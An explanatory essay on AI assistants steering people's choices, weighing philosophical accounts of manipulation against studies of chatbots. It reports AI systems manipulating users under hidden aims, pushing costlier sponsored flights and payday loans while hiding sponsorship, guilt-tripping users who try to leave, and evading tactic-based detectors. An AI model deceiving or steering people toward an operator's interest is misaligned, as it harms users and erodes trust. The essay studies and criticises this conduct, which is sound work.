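The overall rates are low partly because about 40% of the conversations were about software, where users rarely hand over a value judgement. The rates for personal matters are a better guide to what might happen if people consulted a choice engine about a partner or a career. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked what to write to someone they were dating, received complete messages with instructions on when to send them, and seemed to send them almost unchanged. Some users who sent messages Claude had written later came back and said they regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me".

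Users nevertheless gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a higher share of positive ratings than average, which is another reason not to treat approval as proof that advice was good. Among rated conversations, the share with such potential also seems to have risen between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, but mention that the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

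The rates could be too high or too low. A user who regrets following advice may never return to say so, so the figures for actual harm are probably a minimum. The researchers found no case of a user adopting someone else's value judgement, but this would be very hard to spot in a transcript. The grading model came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, where one level separates moderate from severe. The study also covers only one company's assistant, and that company employs some of the researchers.

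It offers some reassurance about McCord's second charge, since it suggests that few people hand all their moral judgement to an assistant in a given conversation. It can't settle the first, because Sharma and colleagues deliberately don't count the loss of a skill as disempowerment unless people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. In their example, a navigator who gives up the stars for GPS isn't disempowered. By the same reasoning, someone who gets a good car from an engine and forgets how to compare cars would probably count as unharmed, although McCord worries about exactly this person. To find out whether judgement weakens, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and occasionally ask them to choose without the engine.

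## Where nudging becomes manipulation

People can lose control of a decision without choosing to give it up. Sunstein (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of his book on manipulation, warns that choice engines might be deceptive or manipulative, and wants the law to guard against this. Lawmakers would then have to separate manipulative influences on Sam from acceptable ones, and people who study manipulation disagree about what distinguishes the two.

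Most accounts place manipulation between coercion and honest persuasion. A robber with a knife coerces Sam, and a friend who explains the interest rate on Sam's credit card persuades Sam. Someone who makes up a statistic to get Sam to repay the card does neither. Few people would defend the made-up statistic, but there are at least four accounts of what makes such an influence manipulative, and ordinary nudges count as manipulation under some of them but not others.

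### Four accounts

Sunstein (2016), quoted in Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2021), defines an influence as more manipulative the more it "fails to sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's ability to reflect and deliberate. A travel app fits this definition if it puts a flashing clock beside a flight so that people will book before they have thought about it, even though everyone can see the clock and it may be accurate.

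Plenty of harmless influences don't engage reflection either. Someone who shouts "Stop!" at a pedestrian about to step in front of a bus is hoping for a reflex. Sunstein could answer that nobody can deliberate in half a second, so the shout engages reflection sufficiently for the situation. But that answer depends on how much reflection each situation calls for, which the definition doesn't specify. Klenk complains that Sunstein relies on an unstated theory of which influences are appropriate.

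Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. In a passage Klenk quotes, they call an influence covert if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Suppose an assistant has learned that Sam books holidays when tired, and so suggests a trip to Portugal late in the evening. Sam may remember the conversation and think carefully about the prices, but still not know why the assistant chose that hour.

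People can manipulate each other openly, which is a problem for this account. Klenk borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father, Mike, thinks is too dangerous. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, knowing how guilty this will make her feel, and she cancels. Janice may know exactly what Mike is doing. In another case Klenk discusses, a worker keeps offering drinks to a recovering alcoholic who is competing for the same promotion, and doesn't hide the reason.

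Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a buyer who sees through a car salesman's flattery was never manipulated, so whether the salesman manipulated the buyer depends on how alert the buyer was. This objection is less damaging, because a poisoner whose victim smells the drink and leaves it has poisoned nobody but is no less to blame. Still, Klenk is right to worry that such a definition encourages governments to teach the public to be watchful when they could restrain the manipulators.

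In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulating people means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for those states. Beliefs should follow the evidence, desires should match what people have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago manipulates Othello by making him jealous when his wife is faithful. Noggle's account also covers the open offer of drinks, which aims at a craving that the recovering alcoholic has good reason not to act on. The standards that count are the ones the influencer accepts, so an adviser who sincerely gives Sam a wrong figure misleads Sam but isn't being manipulative.

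In Barnhill's story, Mike believes that Janice ought to feel extremely guilty for worrying her parents. Noggle judges influencers by their own standards, and by Mike's standards he is correcting Janice's emotions, not distorting them, so Noggle's account doesn't count him as a manipulator. Noggle could judge Mike by the right standards instead, but then an adviser who sincerely gives a wrong figure would also count as a manipulator.

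Klenk looks at why someone selects a particular means of influence. On his account, people act manipulatively if and only if they meet two conditions:

1. They aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method.
2. They disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be to do, think or feel it.

Klenk first called this careless influence, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" made readers think of lazy people, whereas many manipulators plan with great care. One of his examples is a woman who works in online marketing and has no plans to have children. As she approaches thirty, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products from companies that don't care whether she has any reason to want a child. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, but she begins to doubt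 her decision anyway.

Klenk accepts that his definition also covers a parent who distracts a toddler to get a coat on. He applies it to paternalist choice architects too, who may care whether employees have good reasons to save but pick the default because it works better than explaining those reasons. He can accept such cases because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong in itself and suspects that it is often permissible. Anyone who uses "manipulation" as an accusation will find his account too broad and will need a further test to identify the wrongful cases.

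### Six ways to get Sam to repay

Sam asks what to do with the refund, and the assistant is set up to get Sam to repay the card. The table applies the four accounts to six things the assistant might do.

| What the assistant does | Does it fail to engage reflection? | Is it covert, and does it exploit a weakness? | Does it aim to make Sam fall short of a standard? | Is it indifferent to reasons? |
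|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts repayment first and explains the interest | No | No | No | Only if any argument that worked would have done |
| Puts repayment first without a reason | Slightly | Perhaps, if Sam can't tell that the order matters | Only if Sam is supposed to prefer it just for being first | Yes, if the order is there only because it works |
| Says "this costs you $240" instead of "this saves you $240" | Slightly | Perhaps, if Sam doesn't notice the wording | Only if the aim is to make $240 seem like more than it is | Yes, if the wording is there only because it works |
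| Leaves out the option of spending | Yes, for that option | Yes, if Sam doesn't notice the gap | Yes, if Sam is supposed to think there is no alternative | Yes, unless it was only being brief |
| Invents "most people like you repay" | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeals to guilt that Sam confided last month | Yes, if the guilt crowds out thought | No, if Sam can see what it is doing | Only if it aims at more guilt than the debt deserves | Yes, if it would use guilt whether or not Sam had reason to repay |

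The invented statistic is the most widely condemned case, but Sunstein's definition explains it least well. Sam might think hard about why most people repay, and decide that they must know something. The lie would then have engaged Sam's reflection, though with a false fact. Sunstein could say that this isn't sufficient engagement, or that lying is a separate wrong. Noggle's simpler explanation is that the assistant is trying to give Sam a belief that it has no evidence for.

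Leaving out the option of spending the money may have little effect, because Sam already knows about it. It would be much more serious to omit the card that would take over the debt for a 3% fee, because Sam has probably never heard of it. The accounts agree that this omission is manipulation if the assistant makes it to get its way. If the assistant was only trying to keep the answer short, the omission may still harm Sam, but neither Noggle nor Klenk would call it manipulation.

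The accounts disagree more about the wording of the $240, though both versions are true. On Noggle's account, whether the wording is manipulative depends on which way the assistant is trying to move Sam. If it says "this costs you" only to offset Sam's present bias, it is trying to improve Sam's judgement. But the same words could lead someone who already gives next year's savings full weight to overvalue them, and an assistant that used the words knowing this would be manipulating that person. Susser and colleagues would instead ask whether Sam could easily notice the effect of the wording, and whether it exploits a weakness, such as a tendency to mind losses more than gains.

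The accounts also differ on the use of guilt. Suppose Sam wrote last month, "I'm ashamed of this debt," and the assistant now replies, "Remember how ashamed you were?" Sam can see the reply's purpose, so it isn't covert, but it exploits a weakness that Sam revealed in confidence. It would be closer to covert if Sam didn't know that the assistant kept notes and thought the remark was a lucky guess. The assistant could give Sam the same reason to repay without mentioning shame by saying, "Last month you wanted to clear this debt." If the assistant prefers the first version only because it gets more people to repay, the assistant is manipulative on Klenk's account.

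That account casts doubt even on the first row. A developer could test a hundred messages and keep whichever gets the most customers to repay, which might be an accurate explanation of the interest rate. Because the developer never cared whether the message gave Sam a reason, the message meets both of Klenk's conditions. Yet Sam has received a true and relevant fact, and it is hard to see how the message wrongs Sam. Sam does have grounds to distrust the next one, since the developer would have sent a misleading message if it had got more customers to repay. Indifference to reasons is therefore a better guide to whether Sam should rely on a source than to whether a single answer wrongs Sam.

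Noggle and Klenk both define manipulation by the manipulator's aims, and it is unclear whether a language model has any. Klenk allows technology to count either as a manipulator or as a tool people use to manipulate. If we treat an assistant as a tool, the relevant aims are those of the developer and the operator. A developer that trains an assistant on users' approval, without checking how the assistant wins it, is indifferent to reasons in much the same way as the developer that tested a hundred messages. Sunstein's definition doesn't require an aim, so it could also apply to a habit that nobody intended, such as favouring the first hotel in a list.

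### Are nudges reasons?

The second and third rows are based on the assumption that order and wording influence people without giving them a reason. The philosopher Neil Levy rejected this assumption in 2019. Critics say nudges bypass our reasoning and so threaten our autonomy, while defenders reply that this happens all the time anyway. Levy thinks both sides are wrong about how nudges work. In his view, most nudges present reasons to mental processes that evolved to respond to reasons, even if we don't notice those processes.

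One of Levy's examples is a study of lung specialists who read about a patient and decided whether to order a scan. In one group, 54% ordered it. The other group read that someone had already ordered the scan but that it hadn't taken place, and only 29% cancelled it. The original researchers thought this irrational, because the patient's symptoms were the same. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence too, and that a specialist who gives it some weight is reasoning well.

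Levy explains defaults and ordering in the same way, as implied recommendations. It's sensible to follow the advice of someone who knows more than we do, and to rely on it more when we are tired or busy. But this can misfire. Candidates at the top of a ballot paper gain a small advantage, even in Australia, where officials draw the order by lot. Levy thinks voters may be treating the top place as a recommendation when nobody has made one. He compares this to reasoning from a false report, which can mislead even a careful thinker. The advantage is much stronger among voters who know little about the candidates, which suggests that people ignore the order when they have better information.

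If Levy is right, an assistant that puts repayment first is in effect telling Sam that repayment is best, which gives Sam a reason to repay if the assistant has grounds for the recommendation. Levy accepts that a badly chosen default undermines autonomy by giving people a bad reason, as a lie does. His defence therefore covers only honest and well-informed nudges, and Sam still has to work out which those are. Repayment may be at the top because of the interest rate, because the bank asked for it, or because of an accident of training, and the list looks the same in each case. The assistant could remove the doubt by explaining the order in one sentence, which would move its answer from the second row of the table to the first.

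The argument is weaker for the wording of the $240. "This costs you" may tell Sam that the speaker favours repaying, but if that were its only effect, it should influence people no more than "I'd recommend repaying" does. If an experiment comparing the two found that people repaid more often after the loss wording, something besides the implied recommendation would be affecting them.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well while being nudged, but thinks this allows another kind of manipulation, in which designers rely on people to guide themselves towards the designers' ends. Suppose Sam has learned to trust an assistant's first suggestion because it is usually good. A bank that knows this can put its own loan first, using Sam's habit against Sam even though the habit is still reasonable.

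### Does it help to disclose the steering?

Telling people that someone is steering them would be the simplest remedy, but the philosopher Luc Bovens pointed out in 2009 that it might defeat the purpose, because many nudges work best when people don't notice them. Students who learn that the cafeteria has rearranged the food to improve their diet may look for the cake instead. Bovens thought a watchful person should be able to detect each nudge, even if the government doesn't point it out. He didn't think a general announcement that the government uses such methods was enough.

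Disclosing a default seems to weaken its effect less than Bovens feared. In 2015 the economist George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical form about the medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers told some participants about the default beforehand. They told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still influenced what people chose.

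This is good news for anyone who wants to use defaults openly, but whether disclosure protects people depends on why they kept the default. They may have been content with it, or they may have been unable to discount an influence they knew about. It is hard to tell which from a form about medical treatment, because no answer is right for everyone.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice that did have a right answer. Participants in an online experiment decided how much of a fixed income to invest in each period, then picked one of two providers of the same virtual index fund. One provider charged less for each purchase and the other took a smaller share of the final value. Suppose that provider A charges $1 per purchase and 10% at the end, while B charges $5 and 5%. Someone who invests $50 at a time keeps $44.10 of each instalment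 after fees with A and $42.75 with B. Someone who invests $100 keeps $89.10 with A and $90.25 with B. Any growth or loss in the fund multiplies both figures equally, so the better provider for a given investor is the same whatever the market does.

Some participants chose a provider without advice. Others talked to a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which had instructions to promote one provider, picked at random. The share of people who chose correctly rose by 23.6 percentage points when the chatbot promoted the better provider and fell by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Participants in another group learned that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank had a financial interest in their decision. The interest was real, since another participant played the bank and earned a bonus if the investor picked the promoted provider. The disclosure made no significant difference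 to the chatbot's influence.

People who chose the worse fund on the advice of the bank's chatbot were wrong to be content with their choice, because that fund paid less in every possible market. The disclosure they received had failed to protect them. One likely reason is that it gave them grounds to check the advice but didn't make the fees any easier to compare. Greubel and colleagues also cite a study by Salvi and others in which chatbots persuaded people to pick sponsored products, and an explicit notice of the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

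The bank's chatbot was more persuasive than human advisers who stood to earn a commission. When both promoted the worse provider, the chatbot reduced the share of correct choices by 13.6 percentage points more than the advisers did. Disclosing a conflict of interest may therefore be even less adequate for an AI assistant than for a salesperson.

Disclosing a method is different from disclosing a conflict of interest. An assistant could say, "I put repayment first because I think it's best for you," and the method would still work. It would probably stop working if the assistant said, "I made up that figure about people like you," or, "I left out a cheaper card so that you would repay." We can sort most of the six answers by asking whether the assistant could describe what it is doing and why without spoiling the effect. If it couldn't, the answer relies on Sam not knowing what the assistant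 is doing or why.

The appeal to guilt can pass this test. Mike could tell Janice that he is trying to make her feel guilty, and she might still cancel her trip. An assistant could announce that it is bringing up Sam's shame because shame works, and Sam might still feel ashamed. Disclosure removes the secrecy that is part of Susser and colleagues' definition, but it doesn't stop anyone from exploiting a weakness.

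### Agents with hidden aims

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested how people respond when an assistant conceals its aim. They randomly assigned 233 people to one of three agents, all based on GPT-4o. A neutral agent tried to help the user. A second secretly tried to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same kind of hidden aim and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and urgency.

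Some participants dealt with purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others with personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each participant had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. In the purchases, one harmful option was a product that might not exist, another was over budget, and a third had a low price but subscription fees that would eventually exceed the budget. The researchers told the manipulative agents that they would earn 100 points for steering the user to the target, which was one of the harmful options, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. All three agents had some information about the user's personality. Participants rated the options, talked with the agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

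Sabour and colleagues report odds ratios. A ratio of 5 means that the odds of a participant rating the agent's hidden target above the best option were five times as high in one group as in another. The last column of the table converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming that 20% of people with the neutral agent rated the target higher.

| Agent and type of decision | Odds ratio, compared with the neutral agent | Equivalent share, if it were 20% with the neutral agent |
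|---|---|---|
| Hidden aim, purchases | 5.24 | 57% |
| Hidden aim and tactics, purchases | 7.96 | 67% |
| Hidden aim, personal problems | 5.52 | 58% |
| Hidden aim and tactics, personal problems | 5.71 | 59% |

These effects are large, and the list of tactics added little except perhaps in purchases. An operator that wanted to steer its customers could apparently just instruct the model to do it, without knowing any psychology. Most people who talked to a manipulative agent described it as helpful. In an earlier version of the paper, 13% of those who discussed purchases with the second agent, and 29% with the third, mentioned signs of an ulterior motive unprompted. For personal problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. The agent with the list mostly tried to please or charm people, and seldom used guilt or made up facts. It would therefore be a mistake to look for manipulation mainly in answers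 like the last two in Sam's table.

Participants were judging products and problems the researchers had invented, with nothing of their own at stake. The experiment also doesn't show how much the secrecy contributed, because no agent openly promoted the harmful option. The result of Greubel and colleagues suggests that such an agent might have been almost as effective. The experiment also had no group without advice, so part of the difference between the agents could come from the neutral one helping people find the best option. The investment experiment avoids this problem because its chatbot led people to do worse than they did on their own.

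*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a developer who scanned conversations for manipulative tactics would find the ones that affect people most. In the study, 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o about everyday matters, such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the user more dependent on it. In others its hidden aim was good for people, or it had none. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

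The researchers then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the transcripts. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs had moved, so obvious tactics in a conversation may be a poor guide to whether it changed someone's mind. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, but even a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation between people.

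Detecting tactics is still useful. The assistant has done something wrong if it invents a statistic, even if Sam ignores it, but not if it explains the interest rate and Sam changes course completely. The size of an effect is evidence of how much harm manipulation can do, but not of whether an influence is manipulative, so developers have to measure the two separately.

All these researchers told a model to steer people. Google DeepMind (2026) also explicitly prompted a model to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on subjects such as finance and health, in nine studies with over 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. These experiments can show what an assistant can do when its operator wants it to manipulate people, but not how often assistants manipulate people without being told to.

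### Can manipulation for Sam's own good wrong Sam?

Suppose the invented statistic works, and Sam repays the card, saves $240 and is still glad a year later. The assistant removed no option, changed no price and left Sam free to ignore it, so the lie fits the definition of a nudge in *Nudge*. It also made Sam better off by Sam's own standard, as set out in last month's plan. Libertarian paternalism's main conditions therefore don't exclude the lie, although Thaler and Sunstein would be unlikely to approve of it. Those conditions concern people's options and welfare, but a defence of steering also needs some limit on the means.

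One reason for such a limit is that the assistant may be wrong about what is good for Sam, and an honest explanation lets Sam correct it. If Sam's employer is about to cut jobs, Sam might do better to keep the $1,000 for rent. When the assistant explains that the card charges 24%, Sam can reply that a job loss is a bigger worry, and the assistant can change its advice. "Most people like you repay" gives Sam no reasoning to correct, and may persuade Sam that the worry is unusual.

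This can't be the whole objection, because it would disappear if the assistant were always right. Even then, Sam would have decided on the false belief that most people like Sam repay. Sam asked for help in deciding, and the assistant in effect made the decision without saying so. Many people would resent this if they found out, even if things had turned out well, and would have reason to doubt any figure the assistant gave them afterward, even a true one.

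Someone who cares only about welfare may answer that resentment and lost trust are just more harms, which a large enough benefit could outweigh. That seems right in an emergency. A friend who lies to a drunk driver about where the car keys are has done the right thing. But the driver was in no state to listen, so the friend had no better option. An assistant trying to get Sam to repay a credit card can mention the interest. Good intentions excuse manipulation only when honesty would probably fail and the stakes are high, and decisions about a tax refund rarely meet either condition.

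An influence can also be manipulative when the intentions behind it are good, as with Mike, who sincerely wants to keep Janice safe. Shen and colleagues likewise separate whether an influence is manipulative from whether it is wrong, and point out that steering someone away from a considered personal choice could benefit society while being paternalistic towards that person. To judge whether an influence is wrong, they look at how vulnerable the person is, whether the result is reversible, and how much power each side has. Sam could borrow the $1,000 again, which makes the guilt less serious than it would be in a conversation about leaving a partner.

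Sam's consent justifies the appeal to guilt more than the assistant's motives do. If Sam said last month, "When the refund comes, remind me how bad I felt about this," the assistant may bring up the shame because Sam asked it to. The reminder is then Sam's own method of self-control, like an agreement with a friend. Sam should still be able to cancel it, and Sam's request doesn't permit the assistant to exaggerate the shame.

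The invented statistic is much harder to consent to. Sam could tell the assistant to say whatever it takes, but would then have no reason to believe anything it said about the debt.

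## Commercial interests and the rules on an assistant's influence

An assistant that lies to get Sam to repay the card at least leaves Sam with less debt. Now suppose that Sam's bank issued the card and runs the assistant. The bank earns about $240 more in interest over the next year if Sam spends the refund than if Sam repays the card. If the assistant persuaded an extra 5% of 100,000 customers like Sam to spend, the bank would collect another $1.2 million. The bank could use every tool that libertarian paternalists recommend, but libertarian paternalism can't justify using them this way, because it only defends steering that aims at the chooser's own good.

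### When the provider profits

A provider can profit from advice that is also good for the customer. A shop that recommends a reliable laptop may keep a customer for years. This works best when people soon find out whether the advice was good, but a cardholder who pays $20 a month in interest may never trace that cost to one answer from an assistant.

A provider may also profit from longer use, depending on how it charges. If it sells advertising, each extra message is another chance to show an ad. If it sells a flat subscription, each extra message raises its computing costs, but people who use the assistant out of habit are more likely to renew.

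Present bias makes some customers especially profitable. Suppose Sam takes a free month of a service that then costs $20 a month but is worth only $15 to Sam, so keeping it loses Sam $5 a month. By the formula used for the pension form, Sam puts off cancelling whenever the effort is worth more than about $11.67, which is 23 minutes at $30 an hour. If the company makes cancelling take 25 minutes, Sam plans each month to do it the next month and loses $60 a year. If it takes two minutes, Sam cancels today. Kim, who has no present bias, cancels at once in either case.

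Automatic enrolment in a pension plan relies on the same delay. Timing can also help or harm Sam. A bank can help by asking about the refund a month early. A lender can wait until Sam is looking at flights, then offer to let Sam pay later. With a β of 0.7, paying $1,000 later for a trip feels like paying $700 today, so Sam may buy the trip even if it is worth only $800 to them.

### Dark patterns in chatbots

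Dark patterns are designs that lead users into choices that serve the provider against the users' interest. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term for tricks on websites, such as adding an item to a customer's basket without asking. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report from the American nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, applies the term to conversational assistants. It defines dark patterns as deceptive or manipulative design choices, including unintended ones, that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. This definition is broader than accounts of manipulation that depend on the manipulator's aims.

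They gathered dark patterns from existing research on websites, games and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples. The result is a list of 37 patterns in five groups:

- collecting and keeping personal data
- misleading people about facts or about the chatbot itself
- prolonging use
- simulating friendship or emotion
- pressing people to spend

Some of the examples are ordinary choice architecture. Chatbot companies commonly use people's conversations for training unless users find the setting and change it. ChatGPT has ended answers with teasers that offer to reveal something if the user continues. Replika, an AI companion app, advertised that "millions have already met their AI soulmates", although smaller text put its total users at 10 million. Joshi and colleagues also cite a study of companion apps by De Freitas and others. When users tried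 to say goodbye, the chatbot responded with guilt-inducing messages or hints that they would miss something in 37% of cases, and such tactics increased later engagement by up to 14 times.

This method identifies what chatbots could do but doesn't measure how often they do it. Joshi and colleagues found no evidence that any company shows advertisements to people when they are emotionally vulnerable, which is one of the most worrying patterns. The list also includes features that many users like, such as role play and a cute appearance. An assistant can offer a next step to keep Sam talking, but "Shall I send it to the card?" also offers a next step, and it saves Sam twenty minutes. Whether a design is a dark pattern therefore depends on whom it serves, which may not be clear from the design alone.

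### Which assistants carry advertising

ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews (the generated summaries in its search results) all carry advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares the companies' documentation and finds that they share a cautious approach of clearly labelling sponsored units. ChatGPT may show ads below answers to eligible users on the Free and Go plans. Google shows ads by default, placing them above, below and, in some countries, within AI Overviews.

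According to Ji, Xu and Feng's *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reported on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT's advertising was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, though it uses the conversation to decide which ads to show. When OpenAI launched the ads in February 2026, users could avoid them by paying for a more expensive plan or accepting fewer free messages a day. Microsoft also uses the conversation to make ads more relevant, and Meta uses what people say to its AI to personalise ads across its other apps. Anthropic, however, announced in February 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads.

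Under OpenAI's rule, ChatGPT could advise Sam to repay the card and show an advertisement for a holiday underneath. The ad is more like sweets beside a till than a salesperson posing as an adviser. But because OpenAI matches ads to the conversation, Sam may see it just when the money has arrived and present bias is strongest. Keeping ads out of the answer makes the advice more trustworthy, but the page can still steer Sam towards the holiday.

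Banning the ads could also hurt people. Ji and colleagues built an economic model of a single provider that chooses its prices, the quality of each plan and how many ads to show. In the model, advertising can fund a useful service for people who would otherwise have none, while people on plans with few or no ads end up worse off. In some settings, consumers as a whole do best with a moderate limit on advertising, because a complete ban removes the money that funds the service. The result depends on the model's assumptions, including that ads earn more when answers are better, but it is a fair reason to limit how companies advertise rather than ban advertising.

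### When models recommend what pays

A travel site that builds its own assistant might allow advertising in the answers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 language models behave when their operator has sponsors. They told each model that it worked for a booking site with a few sponsoring airlines and suggested, without strictly ordering, that it prioritise those airlines. The model then had to recommend one of two flights to a customer, and the sponsored flight cost almost twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer.

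Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a separate test, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The model had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans, when this was "necessary for the user's benefit".

| Model | Recommended the more expensive sponsored flight | Recommended a payday lender |
|---|---|---|
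| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | At least 60% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | At least 60% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | At least 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% to 1% |

On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Even when the researchers specified that a customer could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the sponsored one 21% of the time.

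In another test, the customer asked the model to book a flight with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of trials. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, but when models raised the alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never promoted payday lenders, nearly always left the sponsorship out.

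A human sales assistant who favours the employer's partners is doing their job, and in a sense these models were too. Recommending a sponsored flight isn't necessarily wrong if the customer knows who is recommending it and why. Not disclosing the sponsorship is harder to excuse, because it makes a sales pitch look like advice. Promoting the payday loans is worse still, because the instructions allowed it only for the user's benefit, and the model could have concluded that the loans had none.

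The experiments are evidence of what a company could get by adding one sentence to its assistant's instructions. They don't show how much real travellers would lose, because they used simulated customers and flights that differed mainly in price. They also don't describe ChatGPT's present advertising, if OpenAI keeps to its rule about answers.

### What a short request can do

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests with ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They also added a sentence to the customer's message to test whether users could protect themselves.

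| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Stop acting for the booking site and be my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

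These differences could matter a lot to Sam. In this version the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, more than Sam's whole refund, and the other flight cost $500 to $700. If each flight is priced at the middle of its range, a customer who always followed the open models' advice would overpay by about $352 on average. Asking for the table would reduce this to $7.50.

The paper's title overstates the table's effect. The request that worked best also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and on the open models that instruction worked almost as well without a table. No version of the experiment used only a table, so we can't tell how much the table contributed. Most of the improvement seems to come from stating a clear criterion, which also protected agents in the airline and retail tests from being swayed by the order of a list. This is less helpful when Sam doesn't yet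 know what to ask for, as with a health plan, where "the cheapest" isn't the easy criterion it is for a flight.

The customer's request also worked better than an instruction from the company. When the researchers told GPT-4o to act only in the customer's interest, its rate fell from 45% to 26%. In the original study, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when given a similar instruction. A company that wants its assistant to serve customers therefore has to test whether the instruction works.

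The result for payday loans was worse than in the original study. The two OpenAI models mentioned a payday lender or loan in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted mentions by keyword search, which could include warnings against the loans, but they found few warnings in the 30 replies they checked by hand. Maier and colleagues think that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve this problem, because someone in distress can't shop around. That is plausible, but they didn't try their requests in the payday test. A table showing what each loan would cost might help even a desperate borrower.

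The replication also gives a reason not to rely on the exact figures in either study. Language models graded most of the answers, and the graders disagreed. On the same 1,000 replies, the share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 47% to 71%, and the share that concealed a sponsorship from 5% to 34%. The effect of asking for a table, however, was nearly the same whichever model did the grading.

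### Do people notice the advertisements?

Wu and colleagues treat disclosure as a minimum requirement, but a label helps only those who see it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inserted products into its answers. It inferred each person's interests and personality from the conversation, then picked a product at random from ten that matched the topic. The 179 participants, who thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality, used it for about half an hour on tasks such as writing stories and planning meals. Some saw no advertising, some saw unlabelled advertising, and some saw the same advertising with a blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

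People rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than the one without advertising. Most people who received advertising noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those whose chatbot labelled its advertising didn't notice the label, and only a few clicked on it. When people wanted fewer ads, they were more likely to ask the chatbot to stop than to open the label's link.

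Once people learned about the advertising, they described it as manipulative and intrusive. The label also reduced their trust in the chatbot and their willingness to follow its suggestions. A label should have this effect if the suggestions aren't impartial, but it means that a company that labels its advertising gets worse ratings than one that hides it. A developer that trained its model on users' ratings could therefore teach it to hide advertising.

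Tang and colleagues used models that are now old, had only about 30 people in each group, and advertised at nearly every opportunity, so real users might react less strongly. Participants also did not have to buy anything. Still, the results suggest that disclosure can fail at an earlier stage than it did in the investment experiment, because many people never notice it.

### What developers promise

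The companies that train the models have published their own rules. In January 2026 Anthropic released a constitution for Claude, a document that describes how it wants the model to behave and that it uses in training. Anthropic writes that it sees "various forms of paternalism and moralizing" as disrespectful. If a legal activity endangers only the person who asks about it, Claude should generally favour that person's autonomy. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider people's long-term well-being. If Sam asks for flights on the day the refund arrives, Claude could mention the debt once and then search. Lecturing Sam or refusing to search would go against the constitution.

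Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. This test resembles Thaler and Sunstein's standard and has the same weakness, because a person might endorse either of two choices on reflection. It is more useful against a chatbot that uses guilt or teasers to keep people talking, since few people would endorse that on reflection.

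Anthropic also gives Claude a test for manipulation. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Inventing the statistic and hiding the cheaper card both fail this test. An appeal to Sam's shame might pass, but Anthropic separately rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, and allows appeals to emotion only if they are accurate and relevant.

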